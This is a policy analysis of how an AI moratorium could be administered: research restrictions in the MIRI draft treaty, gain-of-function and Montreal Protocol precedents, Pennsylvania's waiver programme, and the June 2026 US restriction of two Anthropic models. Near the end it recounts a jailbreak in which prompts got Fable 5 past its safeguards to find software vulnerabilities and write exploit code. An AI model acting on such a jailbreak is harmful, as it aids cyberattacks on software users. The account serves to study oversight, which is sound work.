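| Would a change solve the problem? | Yes | The developer can switch off staff scores and keep customer scores |
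| Decision | Prohibited for staff; the ban does not cover customers | Other laws may still restrict customer scores |

With this record, the developer knows which change would make the product lawful under Article 5 and what to dispute if the official is wrong. For example, it might show that managers never saw the scores and that the call centre used them only for safety. If the official had written only that the tool posed an unacceptable risk, the developer would have to guess which finding to contest.

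## Sorting research into free, controlled and prohibited

Better algorithms would gradually make a limit on training compute ineffective, so the MIRI draft treaty restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

Scher and colleagues worry about different ways of building AI as well as gains in efficiency. Almost all leading systems use deep learning, in which a large network of adjustable numbers learns from data. Other researchers are trying to copy the wiring of the brain or imitate evolution. If one of these approaches worked, it might need far fewer chips, and inspectors who count chips and operations would struggle to detect it. People also learn from much less data than today's models need, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much better methods exist.

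### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four categories:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing needed
- methods of training across scattered sites that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits
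- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The two chip categories are mainly meant to protect verification. For example, a more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, so a secret data center would be easier to hide. Research in these categories is covered however small its effect, whereas a new training method must have a "significant" or "dramatic" effect. Because the list starts with "includes", the agency could also restrict research that fits none of the four categories.

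The agency's Research Controls division would classify all restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research while their government monitored it and gave the division access. Governments would have to ban prohibited research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it themselves. The ban would cover so many activities because a project can span several countries. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

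Other research would remain free. Article VIII encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

The draft has no criterion for deciding whether restricted research is controlled or prohibited, which is its biggest gap. A researcher can ask the division, but the division has no standard to apply. The division can also move the boundary later, so a controlled topic could become prohibited when a doctoral student is halfway through a thesis on it.

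Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers working near the boundary and penalised anyone who crossed it. The United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Monitoring chip research would involve far more people, since the relevant hardware companies employ around a million.

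### Four projects near the boundary

Some invented projects show where the wording works and where it doesn't.

Suppose someone develops a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that halves the computing needed to train a language model. This is clearly a better method of training general-purpose AI, so its classification depends on the word "dramatically". If efficiency triples every year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, halving the computing equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. An official could reasonably call that dramatic or not. The notes on Article VIII would cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, but the Article itself is narrower. If the inventor had tested the optimiser only on small image classifiers, the official would also have to guess whether it would work on language models.

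A safety team could end up in the same position by accident. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Suppose a team looking for signs of deception finds a way to tell what a model gains from each training document, and realises that leaving out the useless documents would cut the computing needed for training by 30%. The restrictions in Article VIII depend on what research "would" do, so the team's good intentions don't protect it. The permission for specific applications doesn't help either, and the Article has no general permission for safety research. If the division prohibited the discovery, the Article has no rule on whether the team could still publish its method for studying the model while keeping the training trick secret. Article IX does require governments to set up a secure way of reporting accidental discoveries, so the team would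 know whom to tell.

A drug-discovery model trained only on molecules and laboratory results is the easiest of these cases, because Article VIII explicitly permits drug discovery. But if the company instead starts with a general language model and trains it to plan experiments, the model might also get better at planning in other fields. The Article's first paragraph exempts application research unless it advances general capabilities "toward ASI levels", meaning superintelligence, while the second permits only research that doesn't advance them at all. Research that slightly improves general planning could therefore be exempt under the first paragraph but not permitted under the second. The company in the hypothetical driving-model case would have the same problem if its research improved reasoning about anything besides traffic.

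Finally, suppose a university writes 2,000 automatically marked programming problems to test whether models can do AI research by themselves. The first category doesn't seem to cover a safety benchmark, because it isn't a method of training. But a developer could train a model on the problems by rewarding correct solutions, and an official might decide that publishing them would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence. Controlled status would suit this project because the ban on publishing applies only to prohibited research, so the university could publish the scores and keep the problems away from developers. But the Article doesn't direct the division to choose that option.

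### The pause on virus research

The closest precedent is the US government's attempt to restrict gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new or stronger properties. In 2011 it emerged that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters thought such work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, but critics feared an altered virus would escape.

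In October 2014 the government paused funding for new projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals, or spread more easily among them through the respiratory route. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. Testing natural strains could continue unless the tests were likely to have the same effect.

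The pause initially stopped 21 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The government allowed exceptions for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security, and NIH later let 10 of the projects resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were trying to adapt the virus to mice, which do not normally catch it, so that they could test drugs and vaccines. The definition covered their work because mice are mammals. Exceptions depended on urgency, so permission to resume did not show that a project was harmless.

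Officials also had to decide what a scientist could "reasonably expect". In 2016 NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, continue work in Wuhan on hybrid bat coronaviruses because it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous. The researchers had to stop work and report to NIH if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. NIH later accused EcoHealth of failing to report a worrying result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. An AI regulator could set a similar threshold, for example by requiring researchers to stop and report if a method cuts training compute by a given amount, but it would need to check results itself.

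A review framework replaced the pause in December 2017. It covered research on any pathogen, only if scientists expected to create or use an enhanced version likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. Developing vaccines and monitoring natural outbreaks did not count as enhancement. Reviewers at the health department considered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether scientists could answer the same question more safely. They had approved two influenza projects by early 2019. Critics complained that too few projects reached the reviewers, because funding officials decided which ones to send.

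In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order came a day before a Biden administration policy was due to take effect and wasted hundreds of hours of preparation by scientists and safety officers, according to Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction*. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some suspended antibody studies had no direct connection to a pathogen.

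The United States Government (2026) published the detailed rules in July 2026, in its policy for stopping high-risk life sciences research. The policy prohibits federal funding for research that could significantly harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Research that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may still receive funding, but an independent body must first review it. Computer-only research remains free unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns.

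These categories closely resemble the MIRI draft's prohibited, controlled and free research, and have a similar weakness. Before doing the experiment, a biologist must distinguish a "substantial risk" from something that "could potentially" happen. The policy also requires officials to weigh the medical benefits of some research against its possible harm to society, so two officials who agree about the biology could still classify a project differently.

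### Does the uncertainty stop harmless work?

Even some scientists who want tighter control dislike the 2026 policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", as Reardon reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy's purpose is to chill all research on infectious disease. In a statement that CIDRAP News quoted in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting this research down would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

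The penalties give researchers a reason to avoid doubtful work. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose current funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years, while abandoning a harmless experiment carries no penalty. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not risky.

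The evidence that these rules stopped useful work is fairly good. In 2014 almost half the paused projects turned out to be urgent enough to resume, and tuberculosis is an odd main target for a policy aimed at pandemics. The evidence that the rules discouraged scientists from proposing harmless work is weaker, because nobody can count the experiments they never proposed. Some fears about the 2026 policy are also predictions, and agencies had 180 days to write guidance that could narrow its categories.

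Supporters of the policy reply that a precise list would be worse. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson praises the review of borderline projects because no set of lists can anticipate everything biologists will try. A list of forbidden AI algorithms would likewise soon be out of date.

Scher and colleagues accept that their restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", but hope for negligible damage to other fields. They defend the restrictions mainly by arguing that the alternative, eventually having to monitor ordinary computers, would be worse. They also expect much of the effect to come from social pressure, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. But these researchers are also the most likely to drop a harmless project when they can't tell whether it is legal.

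This reply is persuasive for research on optimisers, if one accepts the draft's view of the danger, but weaker for interpretability. The halt is supposed to last until researchers know how to control advanced AI, so a rule that deters them from studying models could prolong it. The draft should expressly permit safety research and specify how large a gain in training efficiency must be before a team has to report it. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but a safety team could at least check its results against it.

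### Banning publication

American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. A 1954 law kept this "born secret" rule but let private companies see some of the data so that they could develop nuclear power. The rule also applies outside government, so a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from library books has created secret data.

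Because the rule covers topics, the physicist doesn't have to predict what a discovery might lead to. A similar rule for AI could cover all research on training general-purpose models. It would be clearer than Article VIII, but it would restrict far more harmless work. It would also come very late, since companies and universities around the world already have most of the knowledge, whereas in 1946 the US government controlled most of what anyone knew about building a bomb.

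Courts have not settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article in which Howard Morland used public sources and interviews to explain how hydrogen bombs work. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge temporarily blocked publication, partly because wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to suppress information that private citizens work out for themselves.

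A US law that banned AI researchers from publishing or teaching prohibited research would raise the same question. The government might have a harder case than in 1979, because it would have to explain how one paper on optimisers, among thousands of papers on AI, could contribute to a catastrophe. A narrower approach is to restrict individual discoveries. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and they have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. The inventor at least knows which work the order covers. But this approach depends on inventors applying for patents, and AI researchers often post their results online instead.

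### The EU's exemption for research

The EU AI Act mostly leaves research alone and regulates what people do with the results. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, as Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues explain in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024). This approach is sensible for a law about products but would not work for a moratorium on superintelligence, because a company could still develop the system as long as it didn't release it.

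Researchers may also lose the exemption when they publish. Wernick and Meding argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2026) that uploading a model to a public website could count as placing it on the market, even if downloads are free. Major AI conferences encourage authors to release their code and models, so a scientist who follows normal practice could take on a manufacturer's duties.

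One counterargument is that the Act applies only to systems supplied in the course of "commercial activity", which may not include a university sharing its work. Wernick and Meding respond that the Act also covers public authorities, so lawmakers probably intended the term broadly. No court has settled the question. Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to make universities a priority, but expect university lawyers to be cautious anyway.

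The exemption is even less certain for prohibited systems, because Article 5 bans using them as well as selling them. Suppose a university wants to study commercial software that collects faces from the internet for a recognition database. Its developer did not build it solely for research, so Article 2(6) does not seem to apply. The software is already on sale, so Article 2(8) is a poor fit too. Wernick and Meding conclude that in-house research on such a system could make the university liable, and that the Act leaves very little room to study prohibited AI. The exemption for open-source systems would not help, because it excludes anything that Article 5 prohibits.

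A university that built its own version solely for research would have a better claim to the exemption, at least until it published the software. This perversely makes building another version of a prohibited system legally safer than examining the one already in use. A moratorium should let approved laboratories test existing prohibited systems in isolation and publish their findings, but not release the systems.

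## Granting exemptions

If no carve-out covers a project, its developer can still request an exemption by submitting evidence. Specialists advise an official, who decides whether to grant it. An official who grants an exemption also sets conditions and an expiry date, and the agency publishes the decision.

Governments have granted exemptions at very different speeds. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, arranging a single year's exemptions could take up to three years. In 2020, Pennsylvania handled more than 42,000 exemption requests in about two months.

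### The Montreal Protocol

The parties agreed on a general test in 1992, in *Decision IV/25*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat. A use of a banned substance is "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no alternative is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may produce or import the substance only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, and if existing stocks can't meet the need. A meeting paper published by the Secretariat had proposed to include anything necessary for society's "well-being", which the makers of almost any product could have claimed.

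A company needs its government to nominate the use at least nine months before the parties' annual meeting, or six months for halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, then recommends how much of the substance to allow and for how long. It also looks for existing stocks and for ways to bring in alternatives sooner. The panel reports at least three months before the meeting, a working group open to all parties considers the report, and the parties decide at the meeting. In later reports, the panel also considers which uses no longer qualify.

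The test is easier for methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, mills and warehouses. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* lets a use qualify as "critical" if going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and no feasible alternative suits the crop and the circumstances. The nominating government makes both judgments. The experts review the alternatives, the stocks, the efforts to reduce emissions and the research into substitutes, but the decision does not require them to review the claim of market disruption.

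Developed countries had to stop using methyl bromide by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, apart from exempted uses. The table shows how many tonnes the parties exempted as critical. The data for 2025 come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, and the rest come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

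| Year | All developed countries | United States | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 | Not yet banned |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 6,749 | Not yet banned |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 4,262 | Not yet banned |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 | Not yet banned |
| 2013 | 611 | 562 | Not yet banned |
| 2015 | 412 | 377 | 333 |
| 2017 | 35 | 0 | 255 |
| 2021 | 34 | 0 | 36 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |

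The last exemption was for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where the provincial government had ruled out the main chemical alternatives to protect groundwater. Canada promised not to request another for 2026, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list of exemption decisions ends with the one for 2025.

The early American requests were the most controversial. The United States asked for 10,754 tonnes for 2005, more than all other developed countries combined. It received 37% of its 1991 baseline, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. The Protocol had limited developed countries to 30% of their baselines in 2003 and 2004, so American growers could use more after the scheduled end date than the country could produce or import the year before. The parties held two rounds of informal consultations, which UNEP recorded, and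 then needed an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to settle the matter. They limited new American production and imports to 30% of the baseline and required growers to take the rest from stocks.

That April, the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (2004) ran an article headlined "Disruptive US". Later in the year, the parties granted developed countries another 2,600 tonnes, and the magazine reported that those countries had "managed to get extensions" by arguing that the gas had no economically viable substitute.

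The figures on stocks support the critics. The Protocol allows new production only when stocks are insufficient, but American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the US exemption for 2005. A year later they still held 9,974 tonnes, and the country had produced or imported another 7,613 tonnes for critical uses. The panel notes that private owners may not want to sell, and may be keeping the gas for other countries or for uses outside the ban. That explains why growers could not use all of the stock, but it hardly explains why so much new gas was necessary. Countries also seem to have asked for too much, since the seven parties that reported their use in 2005 needed only 72% of the amount authorised.

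Even so, American exemptions fell every year and ended after 2016, so the procedure eventually became unnecessary. The panel warns that some of the decline may be due to growers using old stocks rather than adopting alternatives. Only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks, and the panel thinks about 1,000 tonnes may remain unreported.

The procedure for exempting critical uses of methyl bromide would be too slow for AI. EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* records that the United States filed its request for 2009 in December 2006. A model that was at the frontier when its developer applied could be ordinary by the time of the decision. Emergency requests are faster. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country only has to notify the Secretariat before using up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency,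 and experts review the use afterwards. An AI agency could copy this for temporary uses of an existing model, for instance after an earthquake. It would be a bad way to approve training, because the new model would still exist after the emergency.

### Pennsylvania's waivers

On 19 March 2020 Governor Tom Wolf ordered Pennsylvania businesses to close unless they were "life-sustaining". His office sorted 306 industry groups and allowed exactly half of them to stay open. A business in the other half could ask the Department of Community and Economic Development for a waiver. The department expected a few thousand requests at most. It received 42,380 in 15 days, WITF reported in *Gov. Wolf's coronavirus business waiver program was flawed, secretive, Pa. auditor says* (2021).

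The Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General's *COVID-19 Business Waiver Request Program* (2021) gives the results:

| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver granted | 7,492 | 18% |
| Waiver refused | 17,077 | 40% |
| No waiver needed | 14,168 | 33% |
| No individual answer, but almost always a general letter about the industry | 3,524 | 8% |
| Blank application | 119 | Under 1% |

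A third of the applicants had asked for permission to do something already legal. They had reason to be confused, because the governor's office issued four versions of the industry list while the department was accepting applications. The form was also vague, asking how the business met the definition of life-sustaining. One owner replied, "Make ends meet," while others wrote hundreds of words.

As many as 63 people reviewed applications on the busiest day, from senior officials to administrative assistants, and none had formal training. Even with all 63 working, each would have had to decide about 45 cases a day to keep up. They had instructions to refuse a waiver if they had any doubt. They did not have to record their reasons, and the database does not identify the first reviewer for almost half the applications. In a sample of 148 applications, the first answer took 1 to 28 days and averaged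 5.7.

The auditors examined 150 applications in detail and considered the final answer reasonable in 103 cases and questionable in 45. The other two applicants never received an answer. One was a company that wanted to make protective equipment, and the department had approved its request without telling it. The auditors deliberately took most of the sample from cases in which the department had changed its mind, so it would be wrong to conclude that 30% of all the decisions were questionable.

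The results on consistency, from the same sample, are worse. The auditors looked at 80 businesses in nine industries that generally had to close, such as gyms and pet services. The first answer each business received was consistent with answers to others in the same industry in 15 cases and inconsistent in 54, and the auditors could not compare the rest. Reviewers had treated early applications differently from later ones, and certain key words often led to a favourable answer. A tobacco shop apparently received a waiver because it also sold food, then lost it 45 days later.

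The programme stopped taking applications on 3 April. Senior staff received a verbal order to close it, and the auditors found no written record of the decision. The department kept correcting its answers until the end of May. Applicants had no right of appeal, which became an issue in court.

A spokesperson told WITF that staff had made every decision professionally. Pennsylvania Auditor General Timothy DeFoor called the process "hastily assembled on the fly" in his department's *DCED Waiver Process for COVID Business Shutdown Flawed*. Both could be right. Nobody could have trained dozens of reviewers overnight, and the auditors admit they had the benefit of hindsight. But reviewers could have typed a one-line reason for each decision in a few seconds, and without those reasons neither the applicants nor the auditors could tell a mistake from a judgment call.

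### How long the queue would be

An AI agency would receive fewer applications than Pennsylvania did, but each would take much longer to assess. Suppose 2,000 developers apply when a moratorium begins, and the agency has 40 reviewers who each decide two cases a week. Together they decide 80 a week, so they need 25 weeks to finish. If the agency can clear whole categories at once, such as small medical models trained only on scans, and these categories cover 70% of the applications, 600 remain and the reviewers need 7.5 weeks.

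New applications make the difference larger. If 60 arrive each week, reviewers who examine every case reduce the backlog by only 20 a week and need almost two years to clear it. If category rules also settle 70% of the new applications, the reviewers finish in about ten weeks.

Clearing cases by category can let dangerous applications through. If one application in 200 is dangerous, the 1,400 that skip individual review will include about seven. The agency could examine a random 5% of those 1,400 in less than a week, but it would have about a 70% chance of missing all seven. It would do better to keep the categories narrow and check the cases nearest their edges. It could also shorten the queue by publishing clear lists of what is permitted before the moratorium begins, so that developers don't apply for permission they already have.

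### Choices at each step

**Application.** Under the Montreal Protocol, governments screen requests before the experts see them. This keeps weak requests out of an international queue, but a company that is out of favour with its own government has no other way to apply. A national agency should therefore accept applications directly. Its form should include specific questions and require a signed statement that the answers are true. Pennsylvania had already received 80% of its applications when it added such a statement, two days before it stopped accepting them.

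**Evidence.** The applicant should usually bear the burden of proof, because it knows its own project best and wants an exception to a rule that binds everyone else. Pennsylvania went further and refused whenever there was any doubt, which is a hard standard for a small company that can't afford extensive tests. Nobody can fully prove that no alternative exists, either. A fair compromise would be to have the applicant show which permitted methods it has tried and why they failed. If the agency still thinks an alternative exists, it should have to name it. The agency could also run the standard tests for dangerous abilities itself, which would help small applicants and make the results harder to manipulate.

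**Technical advice.** The methyl bromide committee can recommend all, some or none of the amount a government requests, or ask the government for more information. Its members declare their interests and decide by consensus. AI experts would have more conflicts of interest because many work for the applicants or their competitors, so some would have to stand aside. Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave a panel that knew little about large training runs. The AI panel should also examine the claimed benefit, which the methyl bromide experts leave to the government making the request.

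**Comments from rivals and the public.** Competitors may know of a permitted alternative that the applicant left out, but they may also want to delay a rival or learn its plans. In Pennsylvania, the department withdrew a massage business's waiver two days after another massage business complained. The complaint was probably justified, but the first business had been open for a month by then. An agency could publish a summary of each application, accept written comments for two weeks from competitors and people the project might harm, and publish those comments. This would delay every decision by two weeks, so applications that fit a narrow category could skip it.

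The rules for exemptions have to specify whether an application is approved or refused if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval puts pressure on officials to work faster. In 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to let countries use it for some administrative steps in permits for renewable energy and electricity grids, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *11 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda*. An official who overlooks a form for a solar farm can usually correct the mistake later. But if large training runs were approved automatically, companies could get permission by sending in more applications than the agency could read. Applications for those runs should count as refused after a fixed period, so that applicants at least know when they can challenge the refusal.

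**Conditions.** The parties to the Montreal Protocol have required governments to request measures such as gas-tight plastic films on treated fields, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. For AI, the equivalents would be training in a monitored facility, testing saved copies of the model, and a ban on releasing its parameters. Users should also report what they did with the exemption. Canada had to account for its last 2.85 tonnes, and the Secretariat confirmed in 2026 that the report had arrived.

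An exemption that expires soon pushes the applicant to look for alternatives, but it also adds renewals to the queue and makes investment harder. Permission for a training run could end when the run finishes or reaches the approved number of operations. Permission to use a system could last a year, as for other permitted systems.

**Publication.** The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* lists some exemptions to the nearest kilogram, including 40,854 kilograms for American dry-cured ham and 914 for research on eggplants. AI companies would object that similar detail would reveal their plans and help thieves identify which models are worth stealing. The agency could withhold code, data and security arrangements but publish the applicant's name, the purpose, the amount of computing, the conditions and the reasons.

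### A test for AI exemptions

An AI agency could combine parts of these tests and add a requirement that neither programme needed, because an exemption for an AI model may be hard to reverse. Methyl bromide breaks down in the atmosphere within about a year, and Pennsylvania could order a business to close again, but once someone has copied a model, no authority can be sure of getting every copy back. The agency should therefore ask four questions.

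| Question | What the applicant has to show | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a substantial benefit? | An estimate of the gain in health, safety or another essential service, which outsiders can check | The main gain is to the company |
| Is there no permitted alternative? | Results from smaller runs, narrow systems or existing models | An alternative gives most of the benefit |
| Can the developer contain it? | A secure site, limited access, and tests at which training must stop | Theft or misuse could do serious harm and the safeguards are weak |
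| Can the agency reverse it? | A way to withdraw the product, and evidence of what a leaked copy would add to what people already have | A leak would permanently spread dangerous abilities |

A project should pass on all four questions. If the agency combined the answers into one score, a promising cancer treatment could make up for poor security, and the most dangerous models would also have the largest benefits to count in their favor. Urgency should not replace any of the questions, although it was enough to restart some of the paused virus research.

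In the hypothetical driving-model case, the company applies on day 0 for permission to use 3 x 10^24 FLOP. It argues that better driving software would prevent deaths, and that a driving system trained within the limits fails too often in roadworks and bad weather. It offers to keep the large model in a monitored data center and points out that anyone can already download the base model. On day 30 the agency refuses, because the base model is general.

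The reason is accurate, but it does not settle any of the four questions. With a public base model, containment and reversibility depend on how much general ability the new training would add. The agency could have approved a small part of the run to measure this, then allowed the rest only if scores on tasks unrelated to driving stayed about the same.

The official may still have been right to refuse, because the company had to make its case and its file contained no test results on reversibility. If so, the official should have explained in the letter that this evidence was missing and which tests would provide it. The reason given, "The base model is general", left the company nothing to fix except the base model, which it had chosen for its generality.

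### Favouritism and the advantage of being first

Favouritism can occur without bribery. In Pennsylvania, legislators and lobbyists sent 159 emails on behalf of about 153 businesses. The auditors found no sign that the emails had improperly changed decisions, but thought some businesses might have received theirs sooner. Six businesses in the sample were initially refused, then allowed to operate after a supporting email. Four of them received permission within four days of the email, while most corrections in the sample came about a month or more after the application. These cases are too few to prove that the emails helped, but businesses without a lobbyist could reasonably wonder whether they did.

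Skill at writing applications also helps applicants get exemptions. Large AI companies will have lawyers who know which words reviewers look for and engineers who can run extra tests. A hospital with one data scientist may submit a weaker application even if its project is better.

Companies that already have an exemption gain a further advantage at renewal. The methyl bromide committee uses the most recent exemption as its baseline for continuing requests. This prevents sudden increases and saves work, but it can make last year's amount seem normal. Canada's exemption was 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020. Australia's stayed between 28 and 33 tonnes from 2011 to 2023, then fell to zero. The alternatives may have been unsuitable during those years, but someone should at least check when the amount doesn't change. An AI company with the only exemption in its field would also have little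 reason to find an alternative that its competitors could use.

An agency can publish figures that would make these problems visible:

- approval rates and median waiting times, by size of applicant and by whether it has held an exemption before
- the share of all exempted computing that goes to the five largest recipients
- the amount each recipient requested, received and used
- every contact from a politician or lobbyist, with the date of the next decision in that case
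- the number of decisions the agency changed, and why.

An approval rate alone does not show whether an applicant was favoured, since a high rate may reflect modest or well-supported requests. For 2005, Japan received all the methyl bromide it requested, the United States 89%, the European Community 76% and Australia 71%. Japan's higher rate is a reason to doubt that the United States was favoured for being powerful. Companies' approval rates have the same limitation, so an agency needs a way to compare similar requests.

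The agency could give a random sample of applications to two teams of reviewers, removing the applicants' names from some files for both teams and from the rest for only one. If the teams often disagreed even about files with no names, the criteria would be too vague. If large companies did noticeably better only when reviewers could see their names, that would be good evidence of favouritism. With a sample of 100 applications, the second review would take the 40 reviewers in the invented example a little over a week.

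## Restricting a model in an emergency

An agency can take weeks to decide on an exemption because the project stays on hold in the meantime, but it may have only hours to act if it discovers a serious flaw in a model that millions of people already use. The US government faced roughly this problem in June 2026, although no moratorium was in force, when it restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were offline about a day after officials heard of the flaw, and the restrictions lasted 18 days.

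### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses AI to find and repair weaknesses in software.

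Some coverage confuses Mythos 5 with an earlier model. An article on Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' articles, dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, but the model released that month was Mythos Preview. The error implies that the government waited two months to act on Mythos 5, when it acted three days after the release.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that officials were uneasy before then. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

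Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts differ on when Anthropic was given 90 minutes to comply. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts them from the written order. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the deadline came in a phone call at 1 p.m. on 12 June, more than four hours before the letter, and Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the letter. This order of events is more likely, since the letter took effect immediately.

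Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't restrict.

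Lutnick gave Anthropic a legal reason but few facts. He mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The export regulation sets that risk as its condition, so citing it does not explain what the models had done. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter had no specific details and officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

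The government's supporters give a different account. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

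Anthropic thought the flaw was too minor to justify the government's response. Amazon's prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report, also thought the response was out of proportion, and officials could easily repeat the tests.

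### What changed in 18 days

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Open to approved US organisations and their foreign employees |
| 30 June | Export controls end; access returns the next day | Export controls end |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that talks had produced "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place for the organisations on an attached list. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who had access, but it is hard to see why a jailbreak of Fable 5 was a reason to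 take Mythos 5 from those organisations.

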